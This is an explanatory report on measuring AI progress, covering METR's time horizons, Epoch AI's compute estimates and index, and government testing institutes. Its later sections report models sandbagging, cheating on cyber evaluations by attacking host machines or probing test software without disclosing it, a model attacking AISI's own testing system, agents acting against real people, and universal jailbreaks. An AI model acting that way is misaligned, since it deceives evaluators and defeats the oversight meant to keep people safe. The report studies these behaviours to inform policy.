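The new set includes far longer tasks than before, but paying several engineers to spend a week or more on each one is expensive, and some of the engineers will fail. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the lengths of the added tasks are estimates. As the horizon gets longer, it depends more on someone's judgement of how long the work would take.

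### What the number does not mean

The hours in a 40-hour horizon measure how difficult a task is for people, not how long a model can run unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than a person on tasks they complete, because they look up less information and often write a program in one go. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task.

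The hours also depend on who was timed. METR's testers were skilled but new to the project, so METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer. In one experiment, Kwa and colleagues gave real repairs from METR's own software to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. The models' success matched what the contractors' times would predict and was worse than the staff's times would suggest. A government that wants to know whether AI could replace an experienced official should therefore expect a much shorter horizon than METR's.

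METR also found that time horizons grew exponentially in other fields, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a model's horizon on software tasks gives little idea of how well the model would handle a planning appeal or a benefits claim.

News reports often leave out these limits. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described AI as "getting twice as good" about every seven months. But the doubling is in the length of tasks, and nobody has shown that a model with twice the horizon is twice as good at anything else.

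### Is every doubling worth the same?

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no AI scale has steps known to be equal, whereas a degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer. Without a scale like Celsius, Lewis argues, nobody can establish whether ability itself is growing exponentially.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the difficulty of each of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 models, and compared it with the time people needed. Difficulty rose steadily with time over most of the range but hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

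Their corrected curve predicted success better than METR's on all twelve of their measures. It mainly changed the estimates for older models, those with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two statisticians do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. The finding matters more for the future, because nobody knows whether tasks of 50 or 500 hours will include another flat stretch, where horizons jump with little real progress, or a steep one, where they stall while models improve.

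In response to doubts about the shape of the trend, METR says that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 far better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It also sees no sign of the slowdown that an S-shaped curve would require. This supports describing past progress as exponential, but the early part of an S-shaped curve looks much the same.

### How good are the human times?

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, but Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of these times are an expert's estimate, used because too few people had succeeded or the timings were invalid. People also often failed at the longer tasks, with only 286 of 558 attempts succeeding on the two task sets that contain them.

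*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the forum user ErnestScribbler (2026), tested how much these uncertainties affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

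If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, this could distort the trend itself, because those tasks would have misleadingly short times and recent models would look worse than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data and has asked METR for it. METR wrote in its March note that the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in both directions.

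### Tests and real work

The most common criticism is that the tasks are too tidy. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes this criticism, and METR largely agrees, describing its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work. Kwa and colleagues had already scored the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or changing surroundings. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. This is a fair defence of the trend, though a computer can mark the answers to even METR's messier tasks.

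The November update added work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The main chart is based on problems with checkable answers, which companies train models on heavily, so these results suggest that it overstates progress on other work. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has written sceptically about AI forecasts, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

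Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. For September 2026, Naam estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal figures of about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compares the same models on both scales, the gaps shrink to 33-fold and 41-fold.

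These ratios probably exaggerate the problem. METR had not measured the models, so Naam's 26.7 hours is converted from a scale built from many benchmarks. Some requests from a company's staff may also be impossible for anyone to complete. And if the companies count the time their own employees would need, the 5- to 18-fold difference in human speed that METR found when it looked at contractors would reduce a 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold.

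A gap of that size would still matter to an employer, and other evidence suggests it is real. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

METR has also begun to study AI's effect inside AI companies, but it needs their permission to do so. In November 2026 it reported that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. The public version was heavily redacted, and, according to Naam, Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence.

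## Epoch AI: counting models and joining benchmarks into one scale

METR's chart tracks one kind of ability. Official reports rely on Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, for many other figures on AI progress, such as how many important models each country makes and how much compute went into them. The AI Index, the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel all use its data.

Leading companies publish less about their models than they once did, so many of these figures are estimates with wide margins of error. Epoch AI also combines dozens of benchmarks into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so readers can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

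### What Epoch AI collects and who pays for it

The main database covers 3,731 AI models. For each one, Epoch AI tries to record the developer, country, size, training hardware and compute. In 2026 it added datasets on the sale, ownership and use of AI chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presented the last of these in September. Epoch AI also tracks company finances. According to its *Data Insights*, compute and other infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

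Epoch AI discloses more about its finances than most monitors do. Most of its money comes from Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI lists about $47.8 million in grants from the foundation since 2022, nearly half of which arrived in October 2026. It has also worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, whose models it tests, and for the EU's AI Office, the British technology ministry, METR and the AI Index. It invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, so it gains a little when the industry does well. It does not lobby, and it says it seeks full editorial independence when choosing partners.

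### How a model becomes "notable"

Counts of "notable" models by country appear in several official reports. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it meets any one of these conditions:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 prices, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than a million monthly users
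- the best performance of its time, usually on a recognised benchmark
- equivalent historical significance
- equal notability in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

The last two rules depend heavily on staff judgment. The citation rule is also unclear, because Epoch AI still gives the threshold as 1,000 citations in a separate description of the dataset.

The totals change as staff add models. They add prominent models within days, but others can take months. Stanford HAI used a copy of the database from 12 February 2026 and counted 95 notable models for 2025, including 50 American and 30 Chinese. The UN panel reports 107, including 59 American and 35 Chinese, and credits the AI Index for these figures. The panel's numbers most likely come from a later copy of the database.

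This casts doubt on the AI Index's finding that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 (95) than in 2024 (98). A delay in adding models could easily explain the drop, though the 2024 total may also have grown since then.

The count also favors companies that release models often. OpenAI had 19 notable models in 2025 and Anthropic had 7, but an Anthropic model led the Arena in March 2026. For a ministry that wants to know which country has the best AI, test results are a better guide than the count.

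### Estimating compute that nobody has published

Epoch AI has a figure for training compute for only 38% of the models in its database. When a developer does not publish one, staff prefer to count the operations. In most language models, each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) takes part in about six operations for every token of training text, two when the model processes the text and four when it learns from the result. This gives

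compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens × passes through the data.

Meta's Llama 2-70B has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it once on 2 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The other main method starts from the hardware:

compute = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved.

Meta reported 1,720,320 chip-hours. Epoch AI calculates 7.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations from this, using 40% of each chip's peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. The two results are within 10% of each other, which is reassuring, but Meta had published almost all the inputs to the calculations.

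Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, mainly from comments suggesting that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The following calculation uses round numbers that are not Epoch AI's own. A leading chip of that period, running at 40% of its peak, performs about 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour. At $2 an hour, $50 million buys 25 million hours, or about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The total would be 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for $20 million and 6.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> for $90 million. Epoch AI's estimate is 3.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, with a range from 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so the true figure could be about three times higher or lower.

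That estimate is just precise enough for applying the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Even the bottom of the range is above that threshold. If the threshold were 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether the model had crossed it.

Other estimates are much rougher. Epoch AI's *Estimation* sorts them into three grades, each with a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 31. GPT-4's compute estimate is graded "speculative", so the top of its range is nearly a thousand times the bottom. A model's grade is based on whichever of its compute, size and training data is least certain, so the compute estimate may be more certain than the grade indicates.

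When staff know almost nothing about how a model was trained, they can estimate its compute from the known compute of models with similar benchmark scores. If the company had found a more efficient way to train, this method would overestimate the compute it used. Epoch AI marks these estimates and warns researchers to leave them out of any study of how compute affects performance.

### Secrecy and the growth of 3.3 times a year

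Companies are disclosing less of the information Epoch AI uses to track models. Stanford HAI reports that developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models. Reported parameter counts have therefore stayed near one trillion for three years, and a reader could wrongly conclude that models have stopped growing. American models still seem to use more compute than Chinese ones, but Stanford HAI cautions that it cannot fully confirm this for recent years because the American developers do not report their figures.

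Even a perfect estimate of the compute used to train a released model would miss most of the compute a company uses for research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth of that paid for the final training of released models, and the rest went to experiments and other work.

The best-known growth figure in this area, roughly 3.3 times a year since 2022, measures the world's total AI computing capacity, not the compute used for training. Much of that capacity runs finished models for customers. The body of the AI Index's research chapter describes the figure this way, but the chapter's overview presents it as growth in the computing power "behind these models". Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the figure comes from a trend in the quantity of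 chips sold each quarter. Secrecy about models hardly affects it, because chip companies report their sales. The compute used to train the leading language models has grown faster, at about five times a year since 2020 according to Epoch AI, but this figure becomes less reliable as developers disclose less.

The April figure of 3.3 is also out of date. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. The older figure averaged the two periods. Over three years, growth of 3.3 times a year multiplies the amount added each quarter by about 36, while growth of 2.5 times a year multiplies it by about 16. An energy ministry that used the April figure to plan for data centres could expect more than twice as many new chips by then as the recent trend implies.

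### Why one benchmark is not enough

Compute is only an input, and the benchmarks that measure results wear out quickly. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text-based benchmarks, many of them taken from developers' own reports. They compared the best score on each with the fifth-best and asked whether the gap was larger than chance would produce:

*S* = e<sup>−*R*²</sup>, where *R* = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference.

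*S* is near 1 when the five best models are too close to separate. The researchers counted a benchmark as saturated if *S* was at least 0.7, and 29 of the 60 were. The share was 43% for benchmarks less than two years old and 55% for those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Keeping the questions private did not seem to prevent saturation, though only four of the benchmarks had private questions. Benchmarks written by experts lasted longer than others of a similar age.

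The figure of nearly half depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. They used the square root of the number of questions, rather than the number itself, to stop very large tests from dominating the results. If the best model scores 80% on a test of 500 questions and the fifth-best scores 75%, their formula gives *S* = 0.85, which counts as saturated. Using the full 500 gives only 0.03. When they tried this second version, the ranking of benchmarks changed little, but fewer than one in five stayed in the same category.

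*S* can also be high when the five best models do equally badly, so a "saturated" benchmark is not always a solved one. A larger test automatically gets a smaller standard error, so the study's finding that larger tests saturate less follows partly from how the formula works.

Scores are still rising quickly toward the maximum on the tests that official reports quote most often. The best model in 2025 scored 93% on GPQA Diamond, missing only about 14 of its 198 multiple-choice questions. Scores on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath rose from 19% to 88% within about 18 months, and the best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose roughly fourfold in 2025.

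New tests are too hard to show differences between early models. The first GPT model and its much better successor, GPT-2, would both score zero on FrontierMath. Following progress over many years therefore requires joining old and new tests into one scale.

### How the index joins them

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method behind the ECI. Google DeepMind funded the paper and two of its staff helped write it, but Epoch AI's *Overview* states that the index belongs to Epoch AI alone.

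The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has an ability, *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, α, which sets how sharply scores rise as ability increases. The expected score is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(*C* − *D*)</sup>).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, which asks models to write code for unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

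Suppose that model A has taken only WeirdML and scored 39%, while model B has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 72%. Turning the formula round gives their abilities:

*C* = *D* + ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / α

A: 145.4 + ln(0.39 / 0.61) / 0.08 ≈ 140

B: 145.4 + ln(0.72 / 0.28) / 0.21 ≈ 150

The formula can then predict the scores on the tests the models did not take.

| | Ability | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
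| Model A | 140 | 39% (actual) | 25% (predicted) |
| Model B | 150 | 59% (predicted) | 72% (actual) |

A ten-point difference in ability corresponds to 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, so a minister who hears that one model beat another "by 20 points" needs to know which test was used.

A computer estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores of models that have taken several of the same tests. The original paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The index now covers 41 benchmarks, and a model needs results on at least four to be included. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and other models are scored relative to those two. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 154 in an earlier version of the index, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4.

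Officials may find the scale most useful when Epoch AI converts gaps in score into time. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the cyber version of its index, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. A government could treat that gap as the time it has to prepare before anyone can download a model with a new hacking ability.

### Has progress accelerated?

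A single long series also lets researchers test whether AI progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. But when they ran their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommended using it only as a prompt for further investigation.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) was a more careful test. It used four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index from a newer version of WeirdML. The researchers tried eight curves on each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. They fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions against later models, then added one more result and repeated this. They judged the curves mainly by their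 prediction errors over the six months after each fit.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit the data best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, perhaps because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained them for. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

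The evidence for a speed-up is therefore good in mathematics and programming. It is weaker for other work, because answers in those two fields are easy to check automatically and companies have concentrated their training there. The three measures also overlap, since FrontierMath results count towards both the ECI and the mathematics index.

The study could not establish what kind of acceleration this was, because several curves that keep getting steeper predicted the data nearly as well as the two straight lines. The straight lines would mean that AI moved once to a faster but steady pace, which a government can plan around. If progress is instead following one of the steeper curves, any plan based on the current pace will soon be too slow.

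Results from later in 2026 suggest further acceleration but do not establish it. METR's newer doubling time is shorter, but METR had changed its tasks. In November, METR found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, but this finding relied partly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to the website Globaia, METR's benchmark trend was steeper than Anthropic's published trend, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. Outsiders cannot test those models, so they cannot check the most recent part of the trend.

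### What a point on the scale is worth

The ECI still has the faults of the 41 benchmarks it combines. If a developer trains a model to do well on popular tests, its ECI will be too high. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the real gap between open and closed models is wider than the index shows. Developers may also publish only their best results, so Epoch AI adds results from its own tests and independent leaderboards. A model's score can change when new data is added, even if the model has no new results, so a quoted score should include its date.

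A single score also doesn't show what a model is good at. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that Anthropic's Claude models were better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their overall ECI would predict. An earlier analysis of nearly the same data had found this pattern so distinct that its author named it "Claudiness". A department choosing a model for programming should use Epoch AI's separate software score.

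In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This follows from the curve the researchers chose and applies to benchmark performance, while other things can grow at different rates. When the index began, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would mean tasks about 16 times as long. That conversion applies to METR's tasks, which are mostly software work, and may not hold for other jobs.

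### OpenAI's money and FrontierMath

Epoch AI's most serious controversy concerned FrontierMath, a test it developed with funding from OpenAI. It did not publicly disclose the funding until 20 December 2024, as AIChief's *Epoch AI Criticized for Delayed Disclosure of OpenAI Funding* recounts. On the same day, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had achieved a record score on the test. OpenAI was the only AI company with access to the problems.

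Epoch AI admitted that it had made a mistake over the disclosure and that OpenAI's access had reduced confidence in the scores of OpenAI's models. It promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks, to give companies equal access to them and to be open about funding from the start.

OpenAI also commissioned Tier 4, the hardest level. This time Epoch AI kept 20 of the 50 problems private so that it could check whether a model did suspiciously well on the other 30. The check is sensible but weak, because each private problem is worth five percentage points. A model that can solve 31% of such problems could score anywhere from about 10% to 50% on the private set by luck, so only a very large advantage on the other 30 would stand out.

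OpenAI was still a client in 2026, when it paid for an audit of FrontierMath's data. Since FrontierMath is only one part of the ECI, any advantage would have a limited effect on a model's overall score. It could matter much more when comparing models on mathematics alone, so an official making that comparison should also look for a test that OpenAI did not fund.

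## Government institutes that test models themselves

Government institutes can test AI models without taking money from the companies that make them, but they still depend on those companies for access.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the leading example, and the UK government calls its testing team the largest of any government-backed AI body. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan. The American institute reportedly had orders to stop publishing in 2026, so outsiders can lose access to a state monitor's results when they most want them.

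### Access by agreement

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no legal power to make a company share a model. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. The work is meant to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers make their systems more secure. Google DeepMind has a memorandum of understanding with the institute on safety research, which Isaac and Larter announced for the company.

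A developer lets AISI's software send tasks to a model and collect the answers. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute sometimes gets a model before its release, or a version with different safeguards from the public one, and most outside trackers get neither. If a public model refuses a question about a dangerous virus, an outsider cannot tell whether it could have answered correctly. With a less restricted version, AISI can measure what the model can do and then test separately how hard its safeguards are to defeat. Testing before release also gives the developer time to fix problems, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way.

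AISI's access to models varies. It often cannot fine-tune a model (train it further on specialised data), so it may miss abilities that a determined attacker could bring out. For AISI's July 2026 study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, researchers could read the raw reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but did not have full access to the reasoning of the earlier GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

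Access to models can also depend on a foreign government. The White House blocked British officials from testing advanced American models but had reversed the decision by October 2026, according to press reports cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

### Cyber, biology and autonomy in numbers

For the Trends Report, published in December 2025, each model usually attempted each task ten times.

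| Ability | How AISI tested it | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level hacking | Models attack a simulated system to find a hidden piece of text | Under 9% success (late 2023) | 50% |
| Biology knowledge | More than 280 open-ended questions, also answered by people with PhDs | About 40% below the experts (2022) | Up to 60% above the experts |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | Open-ended questions about experiments that have gone wrong | First model to beat the experts (mid-2024) | Almost 90% above the experts |
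| Software tasks of an hour or more | Models work alone, and experts estimate how long a person would need | Under 5% success (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Steps towards self-replication | 11 simplified tasks, such as buying computing power | Under 5% success (early 2023) | Over 60% |

In 2025 AISI also tested the first model to complete any expert-level cyber task, meaning one that normally requires at least ten years' experience. Full attacks were harder. AISI reported results for the first three stages of an exercise on a practice network, where an attacker must find nine hidden texts in sequence. Models increasingly completed the easiest of these three stages but seldom the other two.

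These cyber tests also produced the eight-month doubling time that British ministers later contrasted with one of four months. AISI called eight months an upper bound, whereas four months was an estimate, so part of the apparent acceleration could come from comparing the two. AISI also changed the success rate it used, from 50% in December to 80% in 2026, but judging by METR's data, this probably has little effect on the doubling time.

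AISI reports its biology results relative to human experts, which makes them easy to misread. People with PhDs scored only 38% on the biology questions, so a model that did 60% better scored about 61%. On troubleshooting, the experts scored 44% and the best models a little over 80%. AI judges marked the troubleshooting answers, and AISI was still working on how to check such judges.

AISI also tested whether models help people without a scientific background write a laboratory protocol (step-by-step instructions) for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people who used AI as for people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The difference in success rates is smaller than this odds ratio suggests. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, the AI group's rate would be 54%, or 2.7 times as high.

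A successful experiment takes much more than a written protocol, but AISI confirmed in a laboratory that some AI-written protocols work. It also found in internal studies that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This is more direct evidence than most of what the International AI Safety Report had on biological misuse. But AISI gave few details of the internal studies, so outsiders cannot judge how large the effect was.

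The 60% figure for self-replication is the success rate on single tasks, which are simplified versions of what an AI system would have to do to copy itself across the internet. If a system had an independent 60% chance of getting through each of four stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. It would also have to avoid detection. The best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves on new computers and stay there.

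AISI's tests of safeguards probably gain the most from working with developers. For every system they tested, its experts found a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats a model's restrictions across many harmful requests. They needed ten minutes and a publicly known weakness to jailbreak one model, but over seven hours and a new method to jailbreak another released six months later.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) promises a "clear, authoritative picture" of what frontier AI can and cannot do, but AISI says it may underestimate what models can do. In one experiment, its staff spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around a single model, and the model's cyber score rose by nearly ten percentage points. The scores reflect what testers could get the models to do in the time they had, so a low score is weak evidence that a model is harmless.

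### When a model can tell it is being tested

The International AI Safety Report had already noted evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. This weakens a test because the result predicts real behaviour only if the model acts the same way when it doesn't think it is being tested.

Suppose a model never breaks its rules when it detects a test, but breaks them in 5% of other cases. If it detects 80% of tests, the testers will see violations in only 1% of tests (0.2 × 5%). Running more tests of the same kind would make that 1% estimate more precise, but no closer to 5%.

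The same problem affects tests of ability. A model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. Its developer might then release it with safeguards that are too weak. AISI confirmed that models, even open-weight ones several generations old, can sandbag subtly when told to.

AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for signs that models had deliberately underperformed without being prompted to. The monitor checked the models' actions and their chain of thought, the reasoning they write down as they work. It found no case of a model writing that it intended to underperform. In a few cases, though, models detected that they were being tested and acted differently.

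If those transcripts are typical, finding none in 2,700 suggests that such written plans occur in fewer than about one run in 900. That is reassuring about open sandbagging, but the monitor could find only what a model had put into words, so the result provides very little evidence about hidden sandbagging. AISI's other experiments also showed that monitors become less accurate as tasks get harder.

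The July 2026 study weakened even that reassurance. AISI's researchers looked for cheating in cyber tests, meaning actions that broke the rules or went outside the task. Every model they checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked the computer they were running on, or probed the testing software for the answer. They often wrote nothing about it in their reasoning, and when asked afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time. If models can cheat without writing down a plan, they may be able to sandbag that way too.

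Cheating, unlike sandbagging, makes a model look more capable than it is. AISI says its staff read transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in them. It admits that this checking slows its work and may become less effective as models improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) warned that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than AISI had expected.

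### Tests that reached real people

Testing models for dangerous abilities carries some risk for the government doing it. AISI once set up a cyber exercise incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model being tested kept trying, and ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to break into AISI's own testing system. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

In August 2026 AISI reported a more serious case, in which agents in another cyber test had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, it had tightened its control of internet access, begun to monitor tests as they ran and reviewed how it designs them.

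AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Tighter limits make the tests safer but may also make them less realistic. If so, a lower cyber score after October might not mean that a model was less capable than its predecessors, and officials should ask whether the test conditions were the same.

### The American centre stops publishing

The United States has had a similar institute within the Department of Commerce since 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* notes that the agreements were not legally binding. The institute's head at the time, Elizabeth Kelly, has since joined Anthropic, according to Geo News' *Microsoft,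 Google and xAI to give US government early access*.

Under President Trump, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gained more access to models. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then the centre had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers were supplying versions with reduced safeguards. Its access therefore seems at least as good as that of the UK's AISI, and it doesn't need another country's permission.

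The public has seen little of the results. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

The leadership was also unstable. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. The next one, Chris Fall, resigned in July, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. By November the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of its parent institute was filling in. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. The centre also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards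 for Super Intelligence.

The centre was also moving closer to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there and answer to Trump's science and cybersecurity advisers. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

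Critics fear that the government could alter or play down findings to suit the technology industry. They do not point to a known case, but outsiders would find it very hard to spot one while the centre publishes nothing. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

### A Beijing institute and its public sources

Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance co-led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, with researchers from Renmin University and the University of Cambridge. The report draws on published safety tests, records of AI incidents and expert opinion, so it resembles the International AI Safety Report more than AISI's results.

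They also assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of frontier AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Many organisations supplied content or comments, including the AI developers Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax.

Readers can check public sources for themselves, unlike most of AISI's tests. But a government cannot learn from public sources what an unreleased model can do, in China or anywhere else. The paper calls for countries to coordinate their safety tests so that the results are comparable and open to review. That would require the institutes to share far more than they do now.

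### Who checks the testers?

AISI did not name the models or companies in the Trends Report, and it withheld details of its riskiest tests. Withholding the details is easy to defend, because a published test of dangerous biology could help people who want to cause harm, and its questions might end up in training data. Leaving out the names is harder to justify. AISI says it wanted to show trends, not compare products, but a department choosing an AI system would want to know which model's safeguards failed in ten minutes. Companies that share models voluntarily might stop if AISI embarrassed them, although AISI does not give this as a reason for leaving out the names.

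AISI became more open in 2026. It named models in its cheating study and in its results on Mythos Preview. In June it released parts of the software behind its tests, according to an AISI notice. Outside researchers can use that software to examine the method, but they cannot repeat a result without the same questions and the same access to the model. A second institute with both would be a better check. AISI's agreement to share research findings with its Australian counterpart could be a first step toward this.

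Members of the British Parliament want AISI to depend less on goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the current approach. AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to contribute to an industry-wide effort on standards, and it is not asking to impose rules.

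A legal right of access would probably help, because a company could not withdraw its models after a bad result. It would work best for models sold in Britain. It might not cover a model that an American company was still testing in California, and it would not stop the White House from blocking access again.

It also would not protect AISI from its own government. British ministers promote the institute and want AI companies to invest in the country, so they could find its results inconvenient. A legal duty to publish at fixed intervals would make it harder for them to suppress those results quietly. AISI has said only that it aims to publish regular editions of the Trends Report.

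## Ranking countries in AI

Many governments use a composite index to compare their country with others, since model tests don't measure this. The index is a single score made by rescaling several indicators and adding them up with chosen weights. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, produced by the AI Index team, ranks India third in the world, while Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, ranks it 27th.

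Other comparisons are between the best American AI model and the best Chinese one. The AI Index puts that gap at 2.7%. This is one of its most repeated findings, but the percentage has no fixed meaning.

### From 42 indicators to one score

*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) scores 36 countries on 42 indicators, grouped into eight pillars.

| Pillar | Share of the total score | Indicators | Examples |
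|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28.6% | 13 | Publications, patents, notable models |
| Economy | 22.9% | 10 | Private investment, hiring, migration of skilled people |
| Infrastructure | 17.1% | 4 | Supercomputers, internet speed |
| Policy and governance | 11.4% | 3 | National AI strategy, AI laws, mentions in parliament |
| Responsible AI | 5.7% | 6 | Papers submitted to leading conferences |
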